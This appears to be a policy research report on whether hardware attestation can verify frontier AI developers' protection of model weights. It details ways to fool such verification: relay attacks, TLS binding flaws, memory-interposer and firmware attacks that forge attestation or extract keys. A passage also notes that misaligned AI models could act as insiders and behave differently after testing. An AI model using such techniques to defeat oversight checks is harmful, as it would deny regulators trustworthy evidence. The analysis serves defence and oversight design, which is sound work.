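Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. In Parno's version, malware on a user's computer forwards the user's questions to a TPM in a machine the attacker owns.

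Parno wrote the user's assumptions in formal logic and derived the contradiction that the same computer is both trusted and untrusted. The faulty assumption was that a TPM is inside a computer if the computer reports that it is.

Disconnecting the computer from the network is no defence if the attacker has already extracted the other TPM's private key and given it to the malware. Timing the reply doesn't work either, because TPMs at the time took half a second or more to identify themselves, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times.

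The user therefore needs some other way to learn which TPM is in the computer. Parno thought a dedicated port on the case would be the most secure, but expected manufacturers to resist the cost. The best practical option was to print a hash of the TPM's public key on the case. A third party could also certify which TPM is in the machine, but it would need its own way to find out.

Coverage is easier to check in a data centre, because an auditor can record each server's serial number and TPM key when it is installed. But unlike Parno's user, who wanted to know the truth, a developer might itself set up the relay that passes attestation requests to healthy machines. If 190 healthy servers answered for 200, the regulator would notice that ten keys were missing or appeared twice. To hide this, the developer would need ten spare healthy servers and would have to get their keys into the auditor's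 records.

### Binding evidence to a connection

The same problem arises when confidential VMs communicate over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. An ordinary TLS certificate shows whose server is at the other end but not what software it runs, so an intruder may be able to present a healthy machine's evidence on a connection to a different machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the intruder also passes each request to the real service, so everything appears to work normally.

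The usual defence is to include a hash of the server's public key in the signed evidence, for example in AMD's REPORT_DATA field, so that the client can disconnect if the connection uses a different key.

Formal analyses have found weaknesses in several protocols that combine attestation with TLS. Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF protocol send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that an attacker can then divert the client to a different server. The evidence still shows what that server runs, but the client lacks the usual proof of whose server it is.

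A second group of flaws concerns evidence that the server sends during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of binding such evidence to the connection and found that all seven allowed relay attacks. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical description of a protocol.

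Their model includes an attacker who has obtained a healthy machine's temporary private key, for example because faulty software made it predictable. The attack could then go as follows:

1. The client tries to connect to healthy machine A, but the intruder diverts it to machine B.
2. The intruder forwards the client's nonce to A, which returns fresh evidence containing the hash of A's public key.
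3. B presents A's evidence and completes the handshake with the stolen private key.
4. The client finds that the nonce and the key both match, and accepts B.

The remedy is to finish the handshake and then include in the evidence a value that depends on a secret shared only by the two ends of that connection. The client's connection to B and the intruder's connection to A have different secrets, so A's evidence no longer matches the client's connection.

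This flaw has affected real products. The developers of Cocos AI, an open-source confidential-computing system, disclosed it in March 2026, and it was rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. In September, another developer, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues concluded that month that Meta's AI system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast were still vulnerable. A regulator should therefore ask whether the evidence is bound to the connection, what exactly it is bound to, and when it arrives.

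Attested key release is less exposed to simple relays, because the key service encrypts the data key so that only the attested VM can decrypt it. A regulator that only checks whether a machine is healthy lacks this protection, because it sends no secret and any healthy machine can produce a passing response.

### Why load balancers get in the way

Large services usually place a load balancer between clients and servers to spread connections over many machines. Many load balancers end the client's TLS connection, read the request and open a new connection to a server. The client then receives the load balancer's public key, while the evidence contains the server's, so the check fails even without an attack. Spina and colleagues write that this affects most real deployments, since firewalls and content delivery networks often work the same way.

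They suggest three ways around it. The developer can use a simpler load balancer that forwards the encrypted connection without decrypting it, which they recommend for many AI services. The client and server can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and bind the evidence to the inner channel. Or the developer can attest the load balancer too, but then the client has to trust it to pass on requests correctly.

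TLS also lets a client save time by resuming an earlier connection without a full handshake. The client then relies on evidence from the original connection, which may be hours old. Spina and colleagues suggest turning resumption off, limiting it to the interval between attestation checks, or making the client request the machine's current status before resuming.

Binding shows that the machine at the other end of a connection is the one that attested. The regulator still needs other methods to find machines it has never connected to.

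### Finding the other machines

Each method below covers only some of the gaps.

| Method | Undeclared machine on site | Undeclared machine elsewhere | Unencrypted copy on a drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory matched to purchases | Shows that a chip is missing from the evidence | Same, if the developer bought the chip openly | No |
| Binding to a known data centre | No | Catches a machine that answers from the wrong site | No |
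| Network taps | If it communicates through a tapped cable | No | Only if the copy left through a tapped cable |
| Random physical checks | With some probability | No | Rarely |
| Key service log | If it received the key | If it received the key | No |

Inventories are probably the best place to start. A regulator can compare the chip identifiers in the attestation evidence with the chip maker's sales records. Suppose a developer bought 10,000 GPUs, returned 150 and scrapped 50. Then 9,800 should attest. If the regulator sees only 9,760 identifiers, it can ask the developer where the other 40 are. They may be in a storeroom, but they could also be running unattested in five eight-GPU servers.

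The developer could get around this by renting GPUs, buying them second-hand, or buying them through another company. The regulator would also have to require the developer to turn off identifier masking on AMD processors.

**Location binding** would show which data centre an attested machine is in. Ordinary TEE evidence doesn't include a location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence from a TPM that belongs to the data centre's owner, so that a verifier can link the confidential VM to a known site. This makes it harder for a machine elsewhere to answer in its place.

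The proposal treats the data centre's owner as a neutral party that wouldn't risk its reputation by tampering with a server. That assumption is reasonable when a developer rents from a cloud company it has no ties to. But some cloud companies own stakes in the developers they host, and a developer with its own data centre would be vouching for itself.

**Network taps** can record traffic from machines that don't attest. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design for rival states. A tap copies the traffic on the cables into and out of a group of servers, hashes it and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to an isolated checking system inside its own facility. That system reruns the declared work and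 checks that it produces the same traffic.

For a weight store, this would let an auditor ask what data left the building on a given night last month, without the regulator having stored any of it. The developer fails the check if it can't produce data that matches a hash.

The design relies on every cable being tapped, so Cankaya requires guards, inspections and a record of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Groups of a few hundred chips that answer users' requests are relatively easy to tap, because the heaviest traffic stays inside the group. Training is harder to cover, because the verifier must either put the whole training cluster inside one tapped boundary or tap the very fast links between chips, probably by sampling them. The design is also a working draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes, so no regulator could order such a system soon.

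Baker and colleagues also consider using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre is doing. The verifier would compare this estimate with the declared total. That could expose a large hidden workload, but one using 1% of the GPUs would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in power use. To find hidden sites, they suggest using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Their methods are meant to detect the use of thousands of chips for months, so they could easily miss a single server running a stolen model.

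**Random physical checks** can support all of these methods. An inspector picks servers at random, compares their serial numbers and keys with the inventory, and looks for undeclared devices and cables. If 100 of 10,000 servers differ from their records, an inspector who opens 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one server differs, the chance is 3%. Random checks are therefore likely to expose a developer that hides machines on a large scale, but they would probably miss a thief who needs only one server.

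### What a key service log can count

The key service's log looks like the most direct evidence of coverage, since a machine needs the data key to decrypt the weights. The log has to include each processor's identifier before the regulator can count machines, because 6,000 key releases in a month may come from just 200 machines restarting once a day.

Even then, the log covers only machines that asked for the key. Let R be the number of processors in the log, and U the number of other machines that have held unencrypted weights. The number of machines that have ever held unencrypted weights, N, is then:

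N = R + U

The log gives R. It limits N only if U is zero, which requires all of the following:

- The model was trained inside TEEs, which encrypted the weights before they left.
- The data key has never left the key service except through a logged release.
- No approved image passes the data key or the unencrypted weights to another machine.
- Nobody has broken into a machine that had the key and copied the weights out.

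Frontier training probably fails the first condition today. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,250 ordinary servers, saves unencrypted versions to shared storage during training, and moves the finished weights into the key service on 1 March. The service's log starts that day and lists 200 machines. Up to 1,250 training servers may already have held the weights, along with the storage servers and any machine that copied a file from them in February. None of those machines needed a key, so a regulator can't use the log to put an upper limit on how many there were.

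Encrypting the weights again with a new key wouldn't help, because the old copies aren't encrypted. Doing only the final stages of training inside TEEs wouldn't be enough either, because the earlier version of the model would still exist unencrypted, and a thief could use it or finish training it.

The log is still useful for spotting changes. If 200 processors normally receive the key and 212 receive it one week, the regulator can ask about the extra 12. It can also compare the log with the chip inventory. A processor that appears only in the log is in a machine the developer failed to declare, either by mistake or deliberately.

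A regulator could reduce U by having the training servers wiped, and Cankaya describes a way to check the wipe. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory and drives with random data that can't be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it within a time limit. A machine that still held a terabyte of hidden weights wouldn't have room for all the random data, so it would fail some requests unless it could fetch the missing pieces from another machine in time. Filling the memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours.

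The method is at an early stage. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timing test over a network can tell one server's memory from another's, so the verifier might have to disconnect the servers from each other during the test. The method also works only on equipment the verifier knows about, which wouldn't include a drive that someone took home during training.

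## Can the developer, or an attacker with the hardware, forge the evidence?

A regulator that counts attesting machines assumes that nobody can sign evidence for a machine that doesn't exist, or sign a clean record for a machine running something else. Since late 2024, researchers have repeatedly broken this assumption on AMD and Intel server processors. Some of the attacks needed only software, and the rest used equipment that cost less than $1,000.

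### Who guards the hardware?

A customer who rents a confidential VM doesn't have to trust the cloud provider's software, but still relies on the provider's physical security, because the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

This works well enough for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, which would gain little by opening a server to rob one customer. It works badly for a regulator checking a frontier developer that has its own data centre, because the developer employs the guards.

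Blockchain projects already face this problem. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that let anyone's machine join from anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. It shows that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without anyone noticing. Such an operator has both the hardware and a reason to cheat, so this is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the situation a regulator would face.

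Two adversaries matter here, and they want different things.

- A **dishonest developer** wants passing evidence for machines that should fail. It owns the hardware, controls the BIOS and the hypervisor, and can take as long as it likes.
- A **foreign state** wants the weights. It might forge evidence to get the data key from the key service, or read the key or the weights directly from a machine's memory. It has plenty of money and expertise, but it has to reach the right hardware.

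### Attacks through the memory modules

The processor encrypts a confidential VM's data and stores it in ordinary memory modules, which anyone who opens the server can unplug. Intel's earlier TEEs for PCs protected only 512 megabytes, but varied the encryption with every write. Server processors dropped this variation in order to protect up to a terabyte. The same data at the same address now always encrypts to the same result, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't check whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

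BadRAM, which researchers disclosed in December 2024, made a memory module report twice its real size. Two addresses then pointed to the same memory location, so an attacker could use one to reach data protected at the other. AMD's fix checks for this at startup. The later Battering RAM attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. It evades AMD's check because the interposer behaves normally at startup and redirects addresses afterwards. WireTap, from a different team, uses an interposer only to observe memory traffic. Keysight puts the cost of the two interposers at $50 to $1,000. Battering RAM and WireTap both work on DDR4, an older type of memory.

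In October 2025, TEE.fail extended the WireTap method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. From a fully updated Intel machine that would have received a clean pass, they extracted the PCK, the key used to certify the machine's quoting enclave. With the PCK, they could certify their own attestation key and sign any TDX quote on any computer, even one without a TEE.

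The attack also undermined GPU attestation, although Chuang and colleagues didn't extract an NVIDIA key. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own and ran GPU programs without any protection. This was possible because a forged CPU quote can misreport the software that is supposed to query the VM's own GPUs.

AMD's signing key was harder to reach because AMD doesn't keep it in the memory modules. On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that belonged to a program inside a confidential VM. Those keys wouldn't let a developer forge an AMD report, but the same attack could expose other keys kept in such a VM.

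In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that requires $159 worth of parts and one short visit to the server. Their interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data that an attacker has prepared. On Intel TDX, they used this to replace the launch measurement of a VM they controlled with that of a legitimate one. Intel's software then signed the false measurement, so they didn't need to steal a key.

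AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors, so a real fix would require new chips.

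A vendor may still release a fix for an attack it considers out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released updates against a different physical attack, on its security processor, although its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists the attack as outside AMD's threat model. The bulletin includes a status bit for the fix, so a verifier should be able to require that fix.

### Attacks through firmware

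AMD's threat model covers a malicious BIOS or hypervisor, so AMD generally patches attacks that use them. Google researchers found that AMD processors didn't properly verify signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor executes instructions. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with administrator rights on the server could load malicious microcode and break the protection of confidential VMs. AMD patched the flaw, and the attestation report shows whether a machine has the patch.

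Researchers at ETH Zurich have found several ways to interfere with SEV-SNP during startup, when AMD's security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used a modified BIOS to misdirect those writes, which left the table incomplete. The hypervisor could then read and change a confidential VM's memory and forge attestation reports.

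AMD fixed that flaw, but an ETH Zurich team then found another way to reach the same table, an attack called Mior. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that on one current AMD chip, the team read and changed a VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious VM's reports contained a harmless VM's measurement. Mior requires control of the BIOS and the hypervisor, plus a device such as a graphics card. A developer has all of these in every server it owns, while a foreign state would have to take over the host completely.

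AMD's firmware fix for Mior dates from August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December. A regulator that required the fix today might reject most untampered machines.

The same article describes Skyfall, an attack that reads secrets but doesn't forge reports, so it is mainly useful to a thief. The attacker needs to control only the hypervisor. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM whose kernel they had changed to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to stop the VM at that point.

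Most of these firmware attacks are on AMD, but this doesn't show that Intel is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both companies but gave up on Intel because its checks were proprietary and undocumented, while AMD had published enough for them to work with.

### When a patch doesn't help

A patch protects a machine only if its owner wants the machine protected. A dishonest developer could reinstall the old, vulnerable firmware, and AMD's versioned keys are supposed to expose this. Each chip has a permanent secret, s_255, from which it computes a chain of other secrets:

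s_(i−1) = H(s_i)

In simplified form, firmware version 5 receives a secret, s_5. It can hash s_5 to compute s_4 and all earlier secrets, but it can't compute s_6, because nobody can reverse the hash. An attacker who breaks version 5 can therefore sign reports as version 5 or older, but a verifier that requires version 6 will reject them.

All of this depends on keeping s_255 secret. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract it from an AMD EPYC "Milan" processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The chip blocks attempts to read the secret but doesn't properly block changes to the circuits that store it. Anyone with s_255 can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including future ones.

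AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack first requires an older one that AMD had mitigated in 2021. That would reassure a customer whose cloud provider installs AMD's updates and never removes them, but the owner of a Milan server can reinstall the old firmware for long enough to extract the secret, which stays the same when the firmware is updated again. A regulator should probably refuse all reports from this generation of chips, which is practical because they are old.

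### Attacks on TPMs

A TPM is often a separate chip that receives measurements over wires on the server's main board. In the measured-boot example, a server with an altered bootloader sends its TPM the digests 41, 60 and 73, and the register ends at 40. Someone with a device on those wires could replace the 60 with 18. The register would then end at 11, the approved value, and the TPM would sign it.

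The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public review, proposes adding a second root of trust inside the processor's package to measure the early firmware. The processor then communicates with the TPM over an encrypted session that reveals missing or altered messages, and a verifier checks evidence from both the TPM and the second root of trust. The draft doesn't cover attackers who open the chip package or steal the TPM's internal secrets. It also notes that some servers already have programmable chips on the wires between the processor and the TPM, so an attacker who takes one over remotely may not need physical access.

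Other attacks target the TPM's own keys or code. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) cites TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack on TPM attestation that needed no physical access. Shen and Qin mention attacks that target AMD's firmware TPMs by disturbing the processor's voltage, though on consumer processors. In August, TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) reported two more flaws, for which fixes had been available since May.

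| Attack | Access needed | What failed | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Altered settings on a memory module | Protection of AMD VM memory | Patched |
| Microcode signatures (2025) | Administrator rights | Protection of AMD VMs | Patched, and visible in reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 interposer, about $50 | Protection of Intel and AMD memory | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 interposer, up to about $1,000 | Secrecy of Intel TEE memory | Out of scope |
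| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 interposer, under $1,000 | Intel's signing keys, and secrets in AMD VMs | Out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | BIOS and hypervisor | AMD reports and VM memory | Patched |
| Root secret of Milan chips (2026) | Old firmware, software only | AMD reports for any firmware version | No action |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 interposer, $159, plus host software | Intel launch measurements, and protection of Intel and AMD memory | Notified before publication |
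| Mior (2026) | BIOS, hypervisor and an attached device | AMD reports and VM memory | Patch reaching server makers in December |
| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | Secrecy of AMD VM data | Patched |

### What one stolen key can do

A verifier can recognise a machine only by its key, so anyone who copies a PCK out of a processor can use an ordinary program to answer every nonce for any number of nonexistent servers and report any measurements they choose.

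If a developer invented 50 servers this way, all 50 quotes would identify the same processor, because Intel's certificate ties the key to one chip. A regulator that compared identifiers would notice the duplicates. This is an improvement on Intel's older system, in which machines signed anonymously as members of a group. According to *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018), an attacker with one stolen key from that system could impersonate any machine in the group.

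A list of approved chips is also a good defence against a foreign state. Without a list, the state could buy a server, take as long as it needed to extract the key, forge a quote with the approved measurements and ask the developer's key service for the data key. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages the machines signs a certificate for each processor's identifier, and the verifier rejects any processor without one. The check takes about five milliseconds. Intel is developing a similar system, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*.

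Neither system stops a dishonest developer, who owns all the chips on the list. If server 17 has an altered bootloader, the developer can extract server 17's own key and use it to sign quotes that report an unaltered one. The identifier would be correct and would appear only once. Sakurai's design explicitly assumes that the organisation managing the machines is trustworthy and keeps attackers away from them.

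An independent auditor could sign the list instead. Intel's draft allows someone other than the owner to sign, and advises verifiers to show who signed. The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further by having outside members witness a machine's location in person and vote on additions to a shared registry. For a regulator, the outside witnesses would be the main advantage of this process, although Sakurai counts it as a costly drawback. The witnesses could confirm where a chip was on the day they visited, but they couldn't rule out that someone opened the server afterwards.

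**Revocation** helps only after somebody discovers the theft. A chip maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate so that up-to-date verifiers reject it, but TEE.fail leaves no sign in the evidence that a key has been copied. Sakurai points out that the chip maker may take time to act, and that an organisation can withdraw its own certificates faster. Intel's draft has no built-in way to revoke an ownership statement. These statements last five years by default, although the draft recommends a shorter lifetime.

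Revoking one key also doesn't stop the attacker from using the same equipment on another chip. The chip maker could revoke every vulnerable model, but Chuang and colleagues say their attack affects nearly all server TEEs on the market, so regulators would have very little left to check. If a regulator learns that a key was stolen but not when, it may have to discard all of that machine's evidence since installation.

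### Trusting the chip maker

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA each hold the root key for their own processors. Whoever controls a root key can certify a chip that was never made. According to Sakurai, the chip maker also knows either a real chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it, so it might be able to impersonate that chip.

No chip maker is known to have done this, and discovery could ruin its confidential-computing business. But chip makers aren't entirely neutral, because frontier developers are among their largest customers and NVIDIA has invested in several of these developers.

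A government might also compel a chip maker to help forge evidence. All three companies are American, so a European regulator checking an American developer would depend on keys within reach of American courts and agencies. It is unclear whether a court could order a company to sign a false certificate. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone, but dropped the case before the courts settled whether the order was lawful. There seems to be no public case involving attestation keys.

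A foreign state that couldn't compel an American chip maker could try to steal a root key or recruit an employee with access to it. This would probably be much harder than bribing a data-centre technician, but a stolen root key would work against every customer.

Some precautions don't depend on the chip maker's honesty. An auditor's list of chips would let the regulator reject evidence from an invented chip, though not evidence forged in the name of a chip on the list. A public log of all certificates, like the ones web browsers use, would make a false certificate easier to discover. The regulator could also require evidence from components made by different companies, such as an AMD processor and a separate TPM, so that no single company could forge all of it.

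**Open designs** let outsiders inspect the root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google and the nonprofit lowRISC launched in 2019, is an open-source design for a separate security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded in 2022, is an open-source block that chip makers can build into their processors and GPUs. Caliptra could serve as the second root of trust in the Trusted Computing Group's draft.

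There is some evidence that openness helps people find flaws. Shen and Qin recount that after AMD published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, a researcher found several flaws in it. But even when a chip's design is published, customers can't easily check that the factory followed it, and the manufacturer usually still certifies the chip's keys. An open root of trust also doesn't change how the main processor encrypts its memory, so it wouldn't stop an interposer attack on the memory modules.

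### How likely is it that a developer would forge evidence?

Forging the evidence, for example by extracting a signing key, requires deliberate fraud, whereas a written assurance can be false because a manager was optimistic or an engineer forgot about ten servers. Evidence that a determined developer could forge is therefore still useful against the more common problem of a developer that believes its servers are in better shape than they are.

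A handful of trusted engineers could probably forge the evidence. Two researchers extracted the secret from the Milan chip, and six carried out TEE.fail. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their circuit board designs and firmware, so a developer wouldn't have to start from scratch. This weakens the common argument that forgery would need the cooperation of many employees, any of whom might report it.

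Keeping up the forgery would be harder. The forged evidence would have to match every software update and agree with the developer's other records for years, while the engineers involved changed jobs. Legal penalties would add to the risk. In most cases, it would be easier to install the approved software. A dishonest developer could also more easily leave a machine out of the inventory or relay evidence from a healthy one, and I expect a regulator to encounter those problems long before it encounters a forged quote.

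Seals, cameras and inspections would make physical attacks harder, but how much they help depends on the attack. DDRop's interposer has to be in the server during the forgery, so an inspector who opens the server could find it. With TEE.fail, the developer can extract the key and then remove the equipment, so later inspections would find nothing. Seals and cameras would therefore have to be in place before the developer is first alone with the machine. For servers that are already running, an auditor might supervise a reset of the platform's keys and then seal the case. Sakurai mentions that Intel provides a factory reset that can be used this way when a machine is deployed.

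Firmware attacks leave no extra hardware to find. An inspector would have to read the BIOS directly from its storage chip and compare it with the approved version, because the attack falsifies the machine's own report. Even this check would not catch a developer that had already extracted a Milan chip's secret and restored the normal firmware.

### What each adversary can still do

Attestation, combined with an auditor's chip list, current firmware and occasional inspections, would expose a developer's mistakes, neglected updates and most unauthorised changes by individual employees. It would not expose a small group of engineers acting on management's orders who had access to the machines before the auditor sealed them. To detect such a group, the regulator would need evidence from equipment the developer doesn't control, or from someone inside the company.

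A foreign state has less to gain from fooling the regulator. If the key service accepts only listed chips, the state needs physical access to one of them, which is harder to get than the $1,000 worth of equipment. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, supply-chain tampering and legally compelled access as possible routes. The Trusted Computing Group assumes in its draft that motivated adversaries will get physical access to a device at some point. A state that succeeded might read the data key or the weights from memory while the machine continued to pass attestation with genuine evidence.

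A developer's guards and locked doors protect much better against a state attacker than against the developer itself, because the developer, like the regulator, wants to keep thieves out. The regulator can therefore count this physical security as some protection against theft, but not against the developer forging its own evidence.

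## Which claims about people, networks and processes are out of reach?

An attestation quote doesn't describe guards or locked doors, though they may do more than any chip to keep a thief away from a developer's weights. It also leaves out many other security measures that regulators expect. Appendix 4 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists 25 security objectives and a way to meet each one.

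### Sorting the Code's 25 measures

The table sorts the measures by whether a measurement could show they are in place. The sorting is this report's own and does not come from the Code. A "yes" applies only to machines that attest and depends on the same conditions as the earlier claims about the weight store, such as reference values from an independent auditor.

| Measure in Appendix 4 | Can a measurement show it? | Reason |
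|---|---|---|
| 4.1(4) Regular software updates | Yes | Machines report the versions they started with |
| 4.2(4) Decrypting weights only for legitimate use, into non-persistent memory | Yes | A reviewed image can lack any code that writes decrypted weights to disk |
| 4.2(5) Attested TEEs | Yes | The evidence comes from the TEE itself |
| 4.4(3) Sandboxes around models | Yes | The isolating software is part of the measured image |
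| 4.1(1) Strong logins and separate guest networks | In part | A login server can attest that it demands a second factor, but not that staff never share accounts |
| 4.1(2) Email filtering against social engineering | In part | A mail server can attest its filter, but not what staff do with messages that get through |
| 4.1(3) Policies on removable media | In part | A server can attest that it refuses USB drives, but a written policy depends on staff following it |
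| 4.2(1) Registry of every device and location that stores weights | In part | Listed machines can attest, but an unlisted copy produces no evidence |
| 4.2(2) Access controls, with alerts on copying | In part | A measurement can cover the alert settings, but not whether anyone responds |
| 4.2(3) Encryption in storage and transit, with keys on a TPM | In part | Attested software can vouch only for the copies it wrote |
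| 4.3(1) Access only for required people and software, checked every six months | In part | Software can enforce a list, but can't judge who needs to be on it |
| 4.3(2) Security review of software that can reach the weights | In part | A build service can attest that an automated scan ran, but not that a human reviewer was thorough |
| 4.3(3) Hardened interfaces, for example with output limits | In part | The limiter is often a separate device, which would have to attest too |
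| 4.3(4) Few people with unrestricted access | In part | An access list counts accounts, not people |
| 4.4(4) Checking training data for tampering | In part | A program can attest that it scanned a dataset, but not that it would recognise tampering |
| 4.5(6) Intrusion detection on all networks and devices | In part | Each machine can vouch for its own detection software, but not for "all" |
| 4.2(6) Restricted and regularly inspected premises | No | A server doesn't know who is in the room |
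| 4.4(1) Background checks | No | A check changes nothing on the machine |
| 4.4(2) Training on insider threats | No | What staff have learned isn't software |
| 4.5(1) Independent security reviews | No | A signature on the report shows who wrote it, not how good the review was |
| 4.5(2) Frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks) | No | The exercise leaves the approved software as it was |
| 4.5(3) Bug bounties | No | A bounty is a public offer, which anyone can look up |
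| 4.5(4) Integrity testing of staff | No | The result concerns a person's conduct |
| 4.5(5) Channels for outsiders to report problems | No | Somebody has to read the reports and act on them |
| 4.5(7) A team that responds to alerts | No | Software can deliver an alert, but can't make anyone act on it |

That makes four measures in the first group, twelve in the second and nine in the third. Some placements are debatable. Measure 4.2(4) would move down if "legitimate use" were the important part, since no machine can tell whether a use is legitimate. The counts also give every measure equal weight, although attested TEEs might prevent more thefts than all the bug bounties combined.

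Six of the seven measures in group 4.5, which covers checking that the other defences work, are out of reach. The measures in groups 4.2 and 4.3 protect unreleased weights, which are kept in research clusters, where attestation is hardest. Even the measures marked "yes" in those groups may therefore not be attestable in practice for some years.

Spina and colleagues similarly and explicitly leave staff training, incident response planning and access management policies out of their mapping from evidence to controls. Although software enforces access rules, it only applies the access management policy, which defines who ought to have access.

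A regulator could easily forget what attestation leaves out, because attestation evidence is much tidier than anything else a developer can provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one component and wrongly applies it to the whole company. The paper warns that auditors tend to examine what is easiest to read instead of what is riskiest. One of its examples is a company that protects its public service well but its stored model weights poorly.

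### People

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people who work on AI risk, defines a human insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. A machine can't measure trust. When an engineer approves a request, r, the key service receives Sign(k, r), where k is the engineer's private key. The signature doesn't depend on the engineer's motives, so it is equally valid whether the engineer is honest, has taken a bribe, or is acting under a threat to their family.

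Server A's access file, for example, lists six engineers and has the digest 25. If one of them starts working for a foreign intelligence service, the file and its digest stay the same, and the server keeps sending quotes with the approved value, 58.

Vetting has the same problem. A developer might add people to the file only after a background check, but the file would look the same if somebody skipped the check. The developer could have the vetting company sign a certificate for each person, which the key service would require before accepting that person's signature. The regulator would then know that the vetting company had approved all six engineers, but not how thoroughly it had checked them.

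Insiders can do harm without meaning to. The U.S. government definition quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) covers people who use their authorised access to do damage "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes an engineer who is tricked by a phone caller. The paper argues that misaligned AI models working inside government agencies can pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from the one posed by human staff.

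Attestation can show slightly more about an AI insider than about a human one. A model is a file, so a machine can hash it and show that the agent with access to the key service is the same one that the developer tested. No equivalent check exists for an engineer. But the hash doesn't show what the model will do with its access, and a model that behaved well in testing might not behave well afterwards.

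People can also give away secrets that were never in the weight store. RAND has extended its five security levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. Developers can keep weights in a few guarded places, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer can describe a new training method to a competitor without using a server.

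### Networks, premises and suppliers

A server can attest its own firewall rules if it measures them, but not the cabling, the switch at the other end of the cable, or a modem that a contractor connected to the internal network to monitor a cooling unit. An intruder who comes in through that modem bypasses the firewall at the network's edge.

Attested network devices help a good deal. Routers, switches and firewalls with TPMs can report their firmware, and also their settings if they measure those. The Code also calls for 802.1x, a standard under which devices must identify themselves before a switch will carry their traffic. If every switch attested that it enforced this on every port, a forgotten laptop or an unauthorised server would have trouble joining the network. If the attested machines also encrypted everything they sent each other, the route of the cables would matter less, since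 anyone who tapped one would get only encrypted data.

Attestation still doesn't cover a link that bypasses every attested device. The claim that a network has no outside connection is particularly hard to check, because one stray link in one building makes it false. Thiergart and colleagues would let their isolated network span several data centres and offices in different cities, joined by encrypted links, and each additional building is another place where somebody could add an outside connection.

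Attestation has the same limit for physical access as for credentials. A badge reader could attest its firmware and sign its records, and a regulator could then trust that badge 412 opened the door at 2:10 a.m. The record wouldn't show who carried the badge or how many people followed them in.

None of the Code's 25 measures deals directly with hardware suppliers, although its background checks extend to contractors who might get access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues list the supply chain as one of five areas of security, along with networks, physical security, machines and personnel. Attestation mostly provides evidence about machines. It can identify the firmware on a part that supports attestation, but if the factory has added a hidden chip to a network card, the card may report the same firmware as a clean one.

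### Procedures written into code

Processes are more mixed, because developers can turn some of them into software. The two-signature rule for approving images is one example, and the six-monthly check of access rights in measure 4.3(1) could be another. Suppose the key service disables any account that a manager hasn't renewed in the past 183 days. If the regulator has evidence of the key service's code, it knows that no account can stay active longer than that without a renewal. This is much better evidence than a policy document that says managers should check.

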